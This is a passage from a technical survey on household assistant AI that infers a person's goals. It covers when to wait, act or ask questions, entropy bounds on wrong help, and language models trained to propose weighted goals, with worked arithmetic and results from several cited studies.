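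This remedy requires a list of goals and a model of the person, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. In a home it also depends on the discount, because the person can eventually reach every goal. With a discount of 0.99 per step, shortening a chore from 60 steps to 40 raises C from 0.55 to 0.67. The measure then resembles Q_MDP with a belief that never changes, because it gives a goal no extra weight when the person starts working towards it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own.

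Homes also contain people the helper isn't assisting. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained helpers to assist one simulated person in a small grid world while a bystander pursued their own goals. When the helper could only push boxes, the bystander had less effective empowerment than with a randomly acting helper in 49 percent of layouts if the helper inferred the person's goal, and in 43 percent if it increased the person's empowerment. When the helper could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps, this happened in 96 percent of layouts with the goal-inferring helper and 27 percent with the empowerment-increasing one.

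Yang and colleagues suggest that the helper inferring a goal treated the bystander's movements as interfering and froze the bystander to stop the interference. They also tried a helper that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this helper raised it about half the time and made no significant difference in the rest, but the person being helped reached fewer goals. The study measures harm as lost empowerment, so it doesn't show whether bystanders lost influence they cared about.

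Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used empowerment to decide where an assistant that suggests code to a programmer should stop. In training, the assistant learned to complete only the longest stretch of text that was predictable enough according to a language model, and to leave the next decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred it to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often than the alternative's and later deleted 26 percent less of what they had accepted.

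The predictable stretch corresponds to the shared first steps of a chore. With a cut-off at a probability of one half, a helper following this rule would put out two plates for a table setting and then stop, because only one in three settings needs a third. For a dishwasher load, it would stop after one. The rule requires no list of goals, but it still depends on an implicit guess about what the person wants, because a language model that predicts a programmer's next lines has to draw on what such programs are usually for.

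## When to start helping and when to wait

A helper eventually runs out of subtasks that are useful whichever goal the person has. Once the first plate is on the table, a helper that doesn't know how many places the person is setting has to act on a guess or wait for better evidence.

### What a wait is worth

Suppose the helper's best guess is right with probability p. Help with the right goal saves the person G steps, and help with the wrong goal costs them C steps. Acting at once saves, on average,

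pG − (1 − p)C.

The helper can instead stand still for k steps, until the person's movements reveal the goal. It then helps with certainty but k steps late, so it saves G − k. Waiting is better when G − k is greater than pG − (1 − p)C, which simplifies to

k < (1 − p)(G + C).

With G = 20, C = 10 and p = 0.7, the limit is 0.3 × 30 = 9 steps. If wrong help does no harm (C = 0), the limit is still 0.3 × 20 = 6 steps, because the helper can't help at the right table while it is busy at the wrong one.

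The helper should also consider not helping. If a mistake adds 100 steps to the person's work, the maximum wait from the formula is 36 steps, but after 20 steps helping no longer saves any work. Acting at once would add 16 steps on average. So if the goal will take more than 20 steps to become clear, the helper should not help with this part of the chore.

Waiting often makes the goal clearer without settling it. If k steps raise the probability that the best guess is right from p to q, the limit becomes

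k < (q − p)(G + C) / q.

With q = 0.9, the helper should wait up to 6.7 steps instead of 9. If the person's route leads equally well to both tables, q equals p and the helper gains nothing by waiting.

The helper can also do something useful while it watches. For example, handing over some forks might save r steps under either goal. This adds r to the value of waiting, so the limit rises to (1 − p)(G + C) + r. The table shows the effect when the goal takes 12 steps to become clear and r is 6.

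| What the helper does | Steps saved if its first guess is right | Steps saved if it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lays the likelier table at once | 20 | −10 | 11 |
| Stands still for 12 steps, then lays the right table | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hands over forks during the 12 steps, then lays the right table | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The helper should act on its guess if there are no forks to hand over, and wait if there are. If it would have handed them over later anyway, doing so first gains fewer than 6 steps, but part of the wait then adds no delay.

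NOPA, which scores idling at zero, can't make this comparison.

### When the helper can change its mind

The formula assumes that a helper finishes whatever it starts. A helper that keeps watching while it works can drop a wrong guess when the goal becomes clear, after the same k steps. If it then needs u steps to undo what it has done, acting at once saves

pG + (1 − p)(G − k − u)

steps on average. This is more than G − k when u < pk / (1 − p).

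With p = 0.7 and k = 9, the helper should start at once if undoing its work would take fewer than 21 steps. If it has only walked the wrong way, walking back takes as long as the walk did, so u = k and starting at once is better whenever p is above one half. The helper should therefore set off early and wait only before doing something hard to undo, such as putting salmon on a hot stove.

### Help that the person can ignore

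A helper has the most reason to act at once when the person can ignore wrong help without losing anything. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, worked out how much a helper can lose in that situation. In their model, the helper and the person take turns. The helper prepares one possible next action for the person, for instance by opening one of the doors around them. The person takes the action and gains one point if it suits their goal, and otherwise does something else and loses nothing.

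A helper that knew the person's goal would have every offer accepted. Any other helper's loss relative to this one is the number of its offers that the person rejects.

Fern and Tadepalli studied a short-sighted helper, which ignores what it could learn and makes the offer most likely to succeed now. It keeps every goal that is consistent with the person's actions so far, weighted by its starting probability b(g), and offers the action that suits the largest total weight. They proved that its expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the starting belief,

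H = Σ b(g) · log₂(1 / b(g)).

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely.

The proof shows that each rejection removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the offer suited goals with at least half of the weight, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited goals with less than half, the action the person took instead also suited goals with less than half, because otherwise the helper would have offered that action. Only the goals that this action suits remain, so less than half of the weight is left.

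After n rejections, the goals that remain possible, including the true one, hold at most 1/2ⁿ of the original probability. A goal with a starting probability of 1/8 can therefore lead to at most three rejections. In general, a goal g with starting probability b(g) can lead to at most log₂(1/b(g)) rejections. The average of this maximum over all goals, weighted by their starting probabilities, is the entropy.

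If the 661 goals in Online Watch-And-Help were equally likely and the person could ignore all help, this helper would make at most nine wrong offers per chore, because log₂ 661 is about 9.4. If instead the five types of chore were equally likely, and so were the goals within each type, it would make at most 7.2 wrong offers on average. For the 12 table settings alone, it would make at most three.

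The bound is weaker when offers are worth more. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) note that if accepted offers save different amounts, the entropy has to be multiplied by the largest saving. With offers worth up to 6 steps, the bound for the table settings is 3.6 × 6, or about 21.5 steps, which is a large part of a chore of about 70. No helper can do much better than the bound in every case. Fern and Tadepalli constructed a problem in which any helper loses, on average, at least half of log₂ of the number of goals. With 64 goals, that is three rejections, compared with a bound of six.

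A wrong starting belief adds to the loss. If the helper starts from b′ when the true probabilities are b, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

Σ b(g) · log₂(b(g) / b′(g)).

A helper that starts by treating all N goals as equally likely can have at most log₂ N rejections. One that gives the true goal a probability of 1 in 1,000 can have up to nine, and if it gives the true goal a probability of zero, the number of rejections has no limit. By this measure, a vague starting belief is safer than a sharp one that leaves goals out, as NOPA's twenty draws can.

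### What happened in the tests

Fern and colleagues tried such helpers on twelve graduate students. In the first test, a player crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect an object, opening a door before each move, and the helper could open one door per turn. Two versions of the helper reduced the player's actions by 55 and 51 percent. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 percent. An all-knowing helper would have saved only 78 percent, because the player always had to open the first door.

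The helper could also do nothing, but it never chose to. Opening a wrong door was no worse than standing still, and the player kept moving and revealing the goal either way. In the earlier arithmetic, waiting can be the better choice even when C = 0, because wrong help keeps the helper busy. Here, opening a wrong door takes only one turn, and the helper can try another on the next.

The second test used a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, where the player couldn't ignore the help. If the helper fetched the wrong ingredient, only the player could put it back. Fern and colleagues did not let the helper pour ingredients into the bowl, since nobody could reverse that.

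One version of the helper waited until its belief strongly favoured a single recipe, and it saved the players 54 percent of their actions. A more eager version saved 64 percent. The first version probably waited because it uses Q_MDP, which assumes perfect help from the next step on, so standing still seems to do little harm. The eager version probably acted sooner because it assumes that it will never act again, so any useful action seems better than none.

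Neither assumption is true, but the one that makes the helper eager did less harm in this kitchen, where putting back a wrong ingredient took one action. The measure also favours eagerness because it counts only the player's actions, not the helper's.

Fern and colleagues then had the helper look up to three steps ahead and consider what it might learn from the person's responses. With simulated people in the door game, the saving rose from 54 to 62 percent, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, looking ahead made no significant difference. People's first few actions often reveal their goal whatever the helper does, so a helper may not need to plan how to learn it.

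### Where homes break the assumptions

The proof of the entropy bound assumes that wrong help is harmless, which a plate on the wrong table is not.

The proof also assumes that the person accepts every useful offer. If someone turns one down out of habit, the helper rules out the true goal, the same error that NOPA's hard rejection causes. This is a realistic worry because some players in the door game always took their favourite route, whatever the helper did. The helpers in that test could cope because they used probabilities, adjusted to each player's past behaviour, instead of ruling goals out completely.

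The person also has to be competent without help, because otherwise the helper can learn little about the goal from their actions. The helper's list of possible goals has to include the right one. In the model, each offer takes one turn, but at home the person and the helper act at the same time, and a single delivery may take the helper a dozen steps. The person may do the job themselves in that time.

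Fern and Tadepalli proved that without the restrictions on the person and the help, finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even in an environment where nothing happens by chance. Researchers know of no efficient method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. However, the hard cases in the proof involve a person whose actions reveal nothing about the goal until the end, and people rarely act that way when they do something like set a table.

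Some household help comes close to the model, because a person can ignore an open cupboard or a fork that the helper holds out. Computer assistants often fit it even better. When Fern and colleagues applied their method to records of a program that suggests folders for opening and saving files, simulated users needed an average of 1.23 clicks instead of 1.37. Part of the gain came from making new suggestions whenever the user ignored the old ones, and the rest came from considering all 226 folders instead of a restricted set.

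### Locking in too early

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, compared two helpers that watch the person before committing to a guess about the goal with a third that never commits. They generated 500 problems, 100 for each number of possible goals from two to six. In each problem, a simulated person has to reach one of several rooms in a grid, often by finding a coloured key and opening the matching door. The helper can also fetch keys and open doors.

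In one example, a person working alone needs 17 steps to fetch a blue key, open the blue door and reach the goal. With a helper present, the person's first few steps towards the key raise the probability of the true goal from 0.5 to about 0.8. The helper then fetches the key and opens the door, and the person arrives after 11 steps.

Their own helper scores each subtask by how many steps it would save the person under each goal, weighted by how likely the helper thinks that goal is. Picking up a key saves no steps by itself, so it gets the score of the first later subtask that does, such as opening the door the key unlocks. The score doesn't include the helper's own steps or any harm to the person.

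Four other helpers served as comparisons. One uses the same score but always treats the goals as equally likely, so it never infers the person's goal. Another commits to the most likely goal after watching six actions, a rule taken from research on blocking an opponent's plans. A third commits to a goal when its probability passes a threshold. Until they commit, these two also treat all goals as equally likely, so they help while they watch. The simplest helper takes the nearest key to the nearest door.

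The person needed an average of 54.55 steps alone. (The paper's main table gives 40.04, but that row repeats the simplest helper's success rates, and only 54.55 fits the reported savings.)

| Helper | Steps saved on average | With two goals | With six goals | Problems in which it saved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights subtasks by its belief | 13.71 | 14.42 | 11.57 | 65% |
| Locks in at a threshold | 12.03 | 14.53 | 10.53 | 62% |
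| Never infers the goal | 10.14 | 13.29 | 8.20 | 45% |
| Locks in after six actions | 9.93 | 11.44 | 8.08 | 58% |
| Nearest key, nearest door | 4.13 | 1.86 | 5.90 | 40% |

A helper that committed to a guess about the person's goal after six actions saved no more steps on average than one that never inferred the goal. It saved steps in 58 percent of the problems, compared with 45 percent for the other helper, so it must have saved fewer steps when it succeeded or lost more when it failed. Either would make sense for a helper that can't correct a wrong guess.

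The helper without inference also saved about three quarters as many steps as the best helper. It did this by choosing subtasks with a high average value across all the goals, which often meant opening a door that several routes share. Inference saved another 3.57 steps, a useful gain but smaller than the gain from scoring subtasks.

With two goals, the threshold rule did as well as the helper that never locks in, and it saved steps in more of the problems (77 percent versus 70 percent). It did worse than that helper when there were three or more goals. Shen and colleagues explain that a person heading for one goal may pass close to another, causing the helper to lock in the wrong one, as in the earlier example of the plate and the two tables.

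The threshold in this study was very low, at 0.05 above an equal share. The helper locked in on a goal at a probability of 0.55 when there were two goals and 0.22 when there were six. At 0.22, the helper's own estimate was that the guess was 78 percent likely to be wrong. With G = 20 and C = 10, the probability must be above one third even to justify helping instead of doing nothing. The results are good evidence against locking in on a weak guess, but they don't show how a helper would do if it waited for a probability of 0.9.

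The two lock-in helpers also used different inference methods from the helper that never locks in, so locking in may not fully explain the gaps between them. The comparison with the helper that never infers is cleaner, because it uses the same score.

The helper can also walk through walls, which the person can't. In a home, the helper would have to go around them, so help would arrive later and a wrong trip would take longer to correct. A real helper would therefore probably save fewer steps than the one in these tests.

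### When the person makes mistakes

In the main tests, the person always followed the best plan, and the helper's inference assumed as much. Shen and colleagues then made the person choose a random action some of the time. These are the average numbers of steps the person needed:

| Chance of a random action | Alone | Belief-weighted helper | No inference | Threshold lock-in | Lock-in after six actions |
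|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.55 | 40.84 | 44.41 | 42.52 | 44.62 |
| 0.1 | 63.59 | 47.29 | 49.65 | 51.34 | 53.23 |
| 0.2 | 75.25 | 50.55 | 51.75 | 59.62 | 59.62 |
| 0.3 | 90.58 | 57.69 | 60.09 | 69.32 | 70.12 |
| 0.4 | 112.52 | 65.35 | 69.11 | 64.11 | 84.29 |
| 0.5 | 143.84 | 76.18 | 78.26 | 87.07 | 93.06 |

Both lock-in rules did worse than no inference when only one in ten of the person's actions was random. At that rate, 47 percent of six-action samples contain at least one random action, and a helper that has locked in can't use the better evidence that follows. Random actions can't mislead the helper that never infers, because it doesn't use the person's actions as evidence.

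The threshold rule did best at a noise level of 0.4, with 64.11 steps against 65.35 for the belief-weighted helper, although the paper's text describes the belief-weighted helper as best at every level. The 64.11 may be a misprint, because the same rule had 69.32 steps at a noise level of 0.3, where the person made fewer mistakes, and none of the other helpers improved as the noise increased.

Apart from that figure, the belief-weighted helper did best throughout, but it beat the helper without inference by only 1.2 to 3.8 steps. Real people's mistakes are less random than these, since one bad plan can lead to many wrong steps in a row.

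### Helping before a plan fails

Shen and colleagues based their threshold rule loosely on the robot in *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022). They describe that robot as helping once its belief passes a threshold. The robot's decision to help also depends on whether the person's plan is going to fail.

In one scene, Alice puts a bowl in a cabinet and leaves the kitchen, and Bob moves the bowl to another cabinet. Alice comes back and takes a can of soup. The robot infers that she is making soup, because taking the can would be a wasted step if she wanted coffee. It treats soup as her goal and predicts that she will look for the bowl in the wrong cabinet. It can then tell her where the bowl is or put it back where she expects it.

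Telling her is worthwhile even if the robot is unsure about the soup. If the information saves her 20 steps of searching and an unwanted remark is as bad for her as one extra step, speaking is better than silence whenever the probability of soup is above 1/21, or about 0.05. The robot needs to be more confident before moving the bowl, because Bob may have wanted it where he put it.

Another scene in the same study has a deadline. Someone is about to whisper a secret about a birthday party without realising that the guest of honour is just outside the open door. The robot can close the door or send a warning, but neither helps once the secret is out. When help loses all its value at a deadline, the helper has to act before then, even if waiting a few more seconds would make it surer of the person's goal.

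Computation also takes time. In Shvo and colleagues' small test problems, inferring the goal took less than 1.5 seconds and planning the help took less than 2.5 seconds. In larger problems, inferring the goal could take minutes and planning the help took up to five more, by which time Alice would have found the bowl herself.

Language models can respond faster, but they don't necessarily choose the right moment. In *ProToM*, Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested leading models of the time on a puzzle with doors and keys and on Overcooked, and found that they often gave badly timed advice on how to help others. Players succeeded more often and finished faster with a system that inferred each player's goal before deciding whether to speak, and human users preferred that system.

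## Learning the goal by watching, by signals and by asking

A helper that only watches is limited to the evidence it sees during the chore. It can get more by going to look at something or by asking the person. Both take time without getting any of the chore done, so the helper needs a way to judge whether the information is worth the time.

### What an answer is worth

In the earlier scene with the two plates, the helper gives the kitchen table a probability of 0.6. Handing the plates to the person leaves 25 steps, which is better on average than guessing a table (20 steps if the guess is right, 44 if it is wrong). If the helper knew the table, the chore would take 20 steps. The 5 steps saved are the value of information, which is the longest delay the helper should accept for an answer it can be sure of. If a question delays the chore by 3 steps, including the person's distraction, the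 chore takes 23 steps, which is better than acting without asking.

Looking for clues can be worthwhile even if they leave the helper unsure of the goal. Suppose the helper can check the living room for a clue, such as place mats, that points to the right table 90 percent of the time. Following the clue takes an average of 22.4 steps, so the look is worth 2.6 steps. If the clue is right only 80 percent of the time, the look is worth 0.9 steps. A clue that could not change the helper's next action would be worth nothing. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves that the value is never negative, because the helper can always ignore what it learns.

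Q_MDP can't be used for this comparison because it scores each action by the average number of steps the chore would take if all doubt vanished after the next step. It scores the question at 20 + 3 = 23 steps, which is correct, but it would give the same score to any 3-step delay that taught the helper nothing. Standing still for one step, which the earlier comparison left out, scores 20 + 1 = 21, which is better than the question's score. One step later the helper knows no more, so standing still again gets the best score. If the person's movements reveal nothing about the table for 12 steps, the chore takes 32 steps instead of 23.

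Arora and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known puzzle. One of two doors hides a tiger, and opening the other earns 100 points. Listening loses one point and reveals where the tiger is. Opening a door at random earns 50 points on average, and listening first earns 99. Q_MDP averages values, so it scores listening at 100 − 1 = 99 and would listen in this puzzle. Arora and colleagues argue that it never listens, because listening is not the best action for anyone who knows where the tiger is. Their argument holds for a helper that draws one goal and follows the plan for it, but not for Q_MDP here. Q_MDP does fail if standing still loses no points, because standing still then scores 100.

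### Planning over future beliefs

To value a question properly, the helper has to work out what it might observe after each action, how its belief would change, and what it would do next. It can then compare the benefit of hearing the answer with the benefit of standing still and learning only what the person is likely to reveal in the meantime.

The number of beliefs to consider grows exponentially with the number of steps. With the 167 commands an agent typically has in VirtualHome and three possible observations after each, there are 501 beliefs after one step, about 250,000 after two and 126 million after three. Planners that sample only some of these futures tend to neglect actions that gather information. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that these actions delay the reward, so the planner spends less effort on them. The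 planner also has to sample the right follow-up action to find their benefit. If the helper asks which table to use in the first few samples but then puts the plates on the wrong one anyway, the planner rates the question as useless.

*AssistanceZero* attempted such planning on a much larger scale in 2025. The assistant helps a person build a house in the game Minecraft, but only the person can see the design. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs and more than 20,000 actions, though few of those actions are possible at any moment. Placing a correct block or removing a wrong one earns a point, while placing a wrong block or removing a correct one loses a point.

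A neural network uses the history of the game to predict promising actions for the assistant, the expected score, the person's likely next action, and the probability of each type of block at each position. Those block probabilities are the assistant's belief about the goal. A tree search simulates an action by the assistant, draws a response from the predictions about the person, and runs the network again on the longer history. Each branch therefore has its own belief, based on what the assistant would have seen by then. The network only approximates Bayes' rule, but using it avoids planning separately for every possible house.

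A standard trial-and-error learning method did badly on the same task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

With the best simulated people, AssistanceZero's assistant cut the blocks the person placed or broke per house from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. Sixteen real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too tall and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

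Turning off the search after training did not change the results. Planning during training had already shaped how the network chose actions, so a trained helper may not need to search through future beliefs while it is helping someone.

The assistant could move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, but it couldn't ask questions. The results show that a helper can be useful when the number of possible goals is enormous, but not how much of the benefit came from actions chosen to gain information. Mistakes are also easy to fix in this game, since anyone can remove a wrong block in one action.

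### What watching can't settle

Even a helper that plans perfectly can learn no more from a person's actions than those actions reveal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calculate this limit for a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The goal is either a wide shape, with both new blocks beside the stack, or a tall shape, with one beside it and one on top, added in either order.

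The person puts a block beside the stack. If they want the wide shape, this is the only correct move, so a perfectly rational person makes it with probability 1. If they want the tall shape, both moves are equally good, so the probability is 1/2. Let b be the robot's earlier belief that the person wants the wide shape. By Bayes' rule,

belief after = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the new belief is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this by starting on top, because a block there is wrong for the wide shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person can't get the shape they want.

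The formula already assumes perfect rationality, so more careful behaviour by the person doesn't help. In general, if k actions are equally good under the true goal and m under its rival, an action that suits both changes the belief to

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

When k and m are equal, the belief doesn't change at all.

This ceiling applies to a single action. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise 0.4 to 0.57, and a household chore usually provides more evidence as it goes on. The ceiling therefore matters most when the helper has to act early or can't undo what it does. Some goals also can't be told apart for a long time, since a person setting one place and a person setting three may act identically until the first place is complete.

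### Acting in order to be understood

People can break such ties by choosing, among equally good actions, one that shows the helper their goal. If everyone who wants the tall shape starts by placing a block on top of the stack, then anyone who places one beside it must want the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this convention can arise without agreement. They imagine a person who expects the robot to watch naively and make occasional mistakes. A person who wants the tall shape has a slight reason to start on top, because that rules out the wide shape and makes the robot's next move more reliable. A robot that reasons this way about the person treats a block beside the stack as a signal for the wide shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the probability it assigns to the wide shape rises to 1 from any starting point. The person gives up nothing by signalling, because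 both moves were equally good for the tall shape.

The effect depends on how consistently people choose the better action. If the imagined robot has a rationality β of 1, a belief of 0.25 rises to 0.67 under the paper's formulas when the person's β is 3, but only to 0.40 when the person's β is 1.

People may also not signal at all. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape, the rest want the tall one, and everyone avoids mistakes. A robot that watches naively always ends up with the tall shape, so it fails 25 percent of people. A robot that reads signals fails nobody if everyone signals, but if nobody does, half of those who want the tall shape put their block beside the stack and the robot fails them, which is 37.5 percent of all people. The signal-reading robot does better than the naive one only if more than a third of the people who want the tall shape signal.

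Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the objection but reply that a robot that reads signals responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control even if the assumption about signalling is wrong. This argument is good for people who have learned how the robot responds, but weaker for first-time users. Their test is a calculation with idealised players, so it gives no evidence about how many real people signal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted in 2024 that people behave as optimally as this kind of theory assumes. Their helper treats spoken instructions as deliberate communication, which is a safer assumption because people usually speak to be understood.

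The one-step remedy also requires a separate action for each goal. Online Watch-And-Help has 661 goals and only about 167 commands, so no single action could identify the goal.

### Asking before acting

By asking a question, a helper can distinguish between goals that it can't tell apart by watching. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained helpers to decide when to ask. The researchers used Habitat 3.0, a household simulator, with five homes and ten simulated people, each with their own personality and routines. Each simulated day has twelve one-hour steps, and a test lasts either five days with one person or nine sessions that rotate among three people.

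At each step, the helper guesses what the person is trying to do, then what help they need. It can ask a question after either guess, up to a daily limit. In the easier version, the person's activity has three pick-and-place tasks, and the helper sees a video of the first with a written description. In the harder version, the activity has five freer tasks, and the helper gets only the video.

The main version learns from these rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

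| | Its guess was right | Its guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | −1 |
| Asks first | −c | 1 − c |

If the guess is right with probability p, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average and asking is worth 1 − p − c. Asking is better when

p < (2 − c) / 3.

With a penalty of c = 0.2 per question, the helper scores best by asking only when it is less than 60 percent sure. Even with no penalty, it scores best by not asking once it is more than 67 percent sure, because an unnecessary question earns nothing while a correct silent action earns a point. This scoring is strongly biased towards silence. A helper that is 70 percent sure about the salmon would put it on a hot stove without asking, when it should ask first.

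Another version adds a separate penalty for mistakes. Training then favours asking when the chance of a mistake is greater than the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. If the penalty is 3 steps for a question and 24 for choosing the wrong table, the helper should ask before putting down the plates whenever its chance of being wrong is above 3/24, or 0.125.

Helpers that could ask generally gave better help than those that couldn't, and the gains were clearest in the harder version. The two trained versions described above were highly accurate and asked relatively few questions. They often asked a lot at first and less as they gained experience. A language model that had seen two worked examples was also accurate, but it asked more often than any other helper.

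Some of this advantage is built into the simulation. The simulated person always answers truthfully, and the helper replaces its guess with the answer. A real person may answer vaguely, change their mind or ignore the question.

He and colleagues summarise the trade-off in one score:

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

A helper that is right 60 percent of the time without asking scores 0.6. If it asks at every second step, it needs 90 percent accuracy to match that. A helper that asks once at every step can't score above 0.5, even if it is always right. The score penalizes every question equally, which He and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also treats all mistakes alike, so a misplaced fork counts as much as a ruined piece of salmon.

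### Interruptions and wrong help

The assistant in *GOMA* decides whether to speak by estimating how much the information would change a plan. It can tell the person where an object is, or ask about an object whose location the person probably knows. Its questions are about objects, not about the goal. The score of a question is

KL(plan after the answer ‖ plan now) − C,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two plans' probabilities for the next action, and C is the cost of speaking. Silence scores zero. Suppose the assistant would open the fridge with probability 0.5 and an answer would make that certain. The divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If it would already open the fridge with probability 0.95, the divergence is only 0.07, so with C = 0.2 it asks in the first case and stays silent in the second.

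This score measures how much an answer changes the plan, not how many steps it saves. An answer that sends the assistant to one of two neighbouring drawers gets the same score as one that saves it a walk across the apartment.

In 25 simulated VirtualHome scenarios, the GOMA assistant achieved a speedup of 0.56. Another assistant that mentioned objects at random sent 5.4 messages per chore, most of them irrelevant, but still did slightly better than a silent assistant because it occasionally said something useful. With twelve real participants, that advantage disappeared because they stopped paying attention. Besides taking time to hear, an unnecessary message can therefore make people less likely to listen to the next one, an effect that doesn't appear in simulations where the person reads every message.

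Wrong help can create far more work for the person. Patel and Chernova measured this in VirtualHome with household routines. A language model decided whether the person would accept each of the robot's actions, undo it or move the object somewhere else. The robot never asked questions. With their planning method, the robot saved a net 17.7 percent of the person's usual actions. A robot that used a language model without that method scored −174.5 percent, which means the person had to perform about 1.7 extra actions for every usual one.

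When the robot helped with the person's current goal, 62 percent of its actions were right. If a right action saves the person one action and a wrong one adds one, acting without asking saves 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 actions on average. Asking first whether to go ahead prevents the mistakes and raises the saving to 0.62, so it is worthwhile if the interruption takes the person less effort than 0.38 of an action. An open question that always leads to the right action saves one full action, which raises that limit to 0.76.

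If a mistake would waste 20 actions, the robot shouldn't act on a guess that has a 62 percent chance of being right. Its alternative to asking is to leave the object alone, so asking for permission is worth at most 0.62 of an action. For a small favour that could go badly wrong, the robot may do best to neither ask nor help.

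## Training a language model to propose several weighted goals

A helper can also learn more from the movements it already sees, without taking any of the person's time. NOPA's network has to learn which goals to propose from example episodes, whereas a language model already encodes everyday facts, such as that forks go with plates and that salmon doesn't belong in a dishwasher. MindZero (Zhang et al., 2026) trains a small language model to use this knowledge to list candidate goals and assign each a probability.

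At every step, the model reads a text description of the apartment, including the contents of each cupboard and what the person is holding, has done so far and is doing now. It then writes ten candidate goals, each with a type of chore, a list of objects with counts, a destination and a probability. In the plate scene, it might give 0.4 to two places at the kitchen table, 0.2 to three places there and 0.15 to two places at the coffee table, and divide the rest among seven other goals. The model produces this list in one pass, without planning how the person would pursue each goal.

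A particle filter carries the candidate goals from step to step, and NOPA's planner chooses the subtask. NOPA estimates the probability of a placement by counting particles. With weighted goals, the natural equivalent is to add up the weights of the goals that include that placement, so a second plate on the kitchen table would have a probability of at least 0.6 here.

### A reward without the right answer

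Recordings of people at home are rarely labeled with each person's goal. MindZero therefore trains the model without using the true goal. It rewards the model for proposing goals that explain the person's actions, which Zhang and colleagues compare to an answer key.

Each candidate goal g gets a score f(g), which is the likelihood of the person's actions if g were the goal, multiplied by the prior probability of g. In the household version, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimates both numbers. The prior is there to prevent a trick. A goal that includes every object in the home makes almost any action likely, so likelihood alone would reward the model for proposing it. These numbers are invented:

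| Candidate goal | Likelihood of the actions | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two places at the kitchen table | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Two places at the coffee table | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Everything in the home on the kitchen table | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

If the model gives each goal the weight q(g), its reward is

Σ q(g) · log f(g) − Σ q(g) · log q(g).

The first sum is the average log score of the proposed goals. The second part is the entropy of the weights. Here is the reward for several ways of dividing the weight between the first two goals, using natural logarithms:

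| Weights | Average log score | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | −3.36 | 0.69 | −2.67 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | −3.09 | 0.56 | −2.53 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | −2.92 | 0.33 | −2.60 |
| 1 and 0 | −2.81 | 0 | −2.81 |

The best weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same weights, since 0.06 is three quarters of 0.08. Without the entropy term, the reward would be the second column alone, and the model would maximize it by putting all the weight on the first goal.

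This is true for any set of scores. Let F be their total, here 0.08. The reward can then be rewritten as

log F − Σ q(g) · log( q(g) / (f(g)/F) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's weights and the Bayesian ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the model gets the most reward for reporting the Bayesian probabilities. This requires the entropy term to have its full weight. At half weight, the model would get the most reward for reporting 0.9 and 0.1.

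The model can also get a higher reward by finding more good goals. Adding a third goal with a score of 0.02 raises F to 0.10 and the best possible reward from −2.53 to −2.30. Listing the same goal twice would also raise the reward, so the formula works as intended only if the goals on the list differ. The instructions ask the model for diverse goals.

During training, the model writes 32 answers for each moment of a chore, and the answers that score above the group's average are made more likely. The household model trained on only 20 episodes (968 steps), while even the smaller of NOPA's two training sets had 300 episodes. MindZero needs fewer episodes partly because it starts from a model that has already learned a lot about kitchens from text.

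The weights can only be as good as the scores. If Qwen3-235B scores the evidence for the kitchen table too highly, the small model learns to be overconfident, and training never compares its guesses with what the person wanted. The prior also describes households in general, and as *Robots That Take Initiative* points out, a robot that uses the same goal distribution for everybody can't use the time of day to predict that one person will want coffee at eight.

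### Speedups in the simulated homes

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 16 episodes of Online Watch-And-Help, running each episode three times. Only the source of the guesses changed. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations in trillions, which the companies behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini don't disclose.

| Source of the guesses | Speedup | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2% | |
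| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% | 656 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 1,102 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | |
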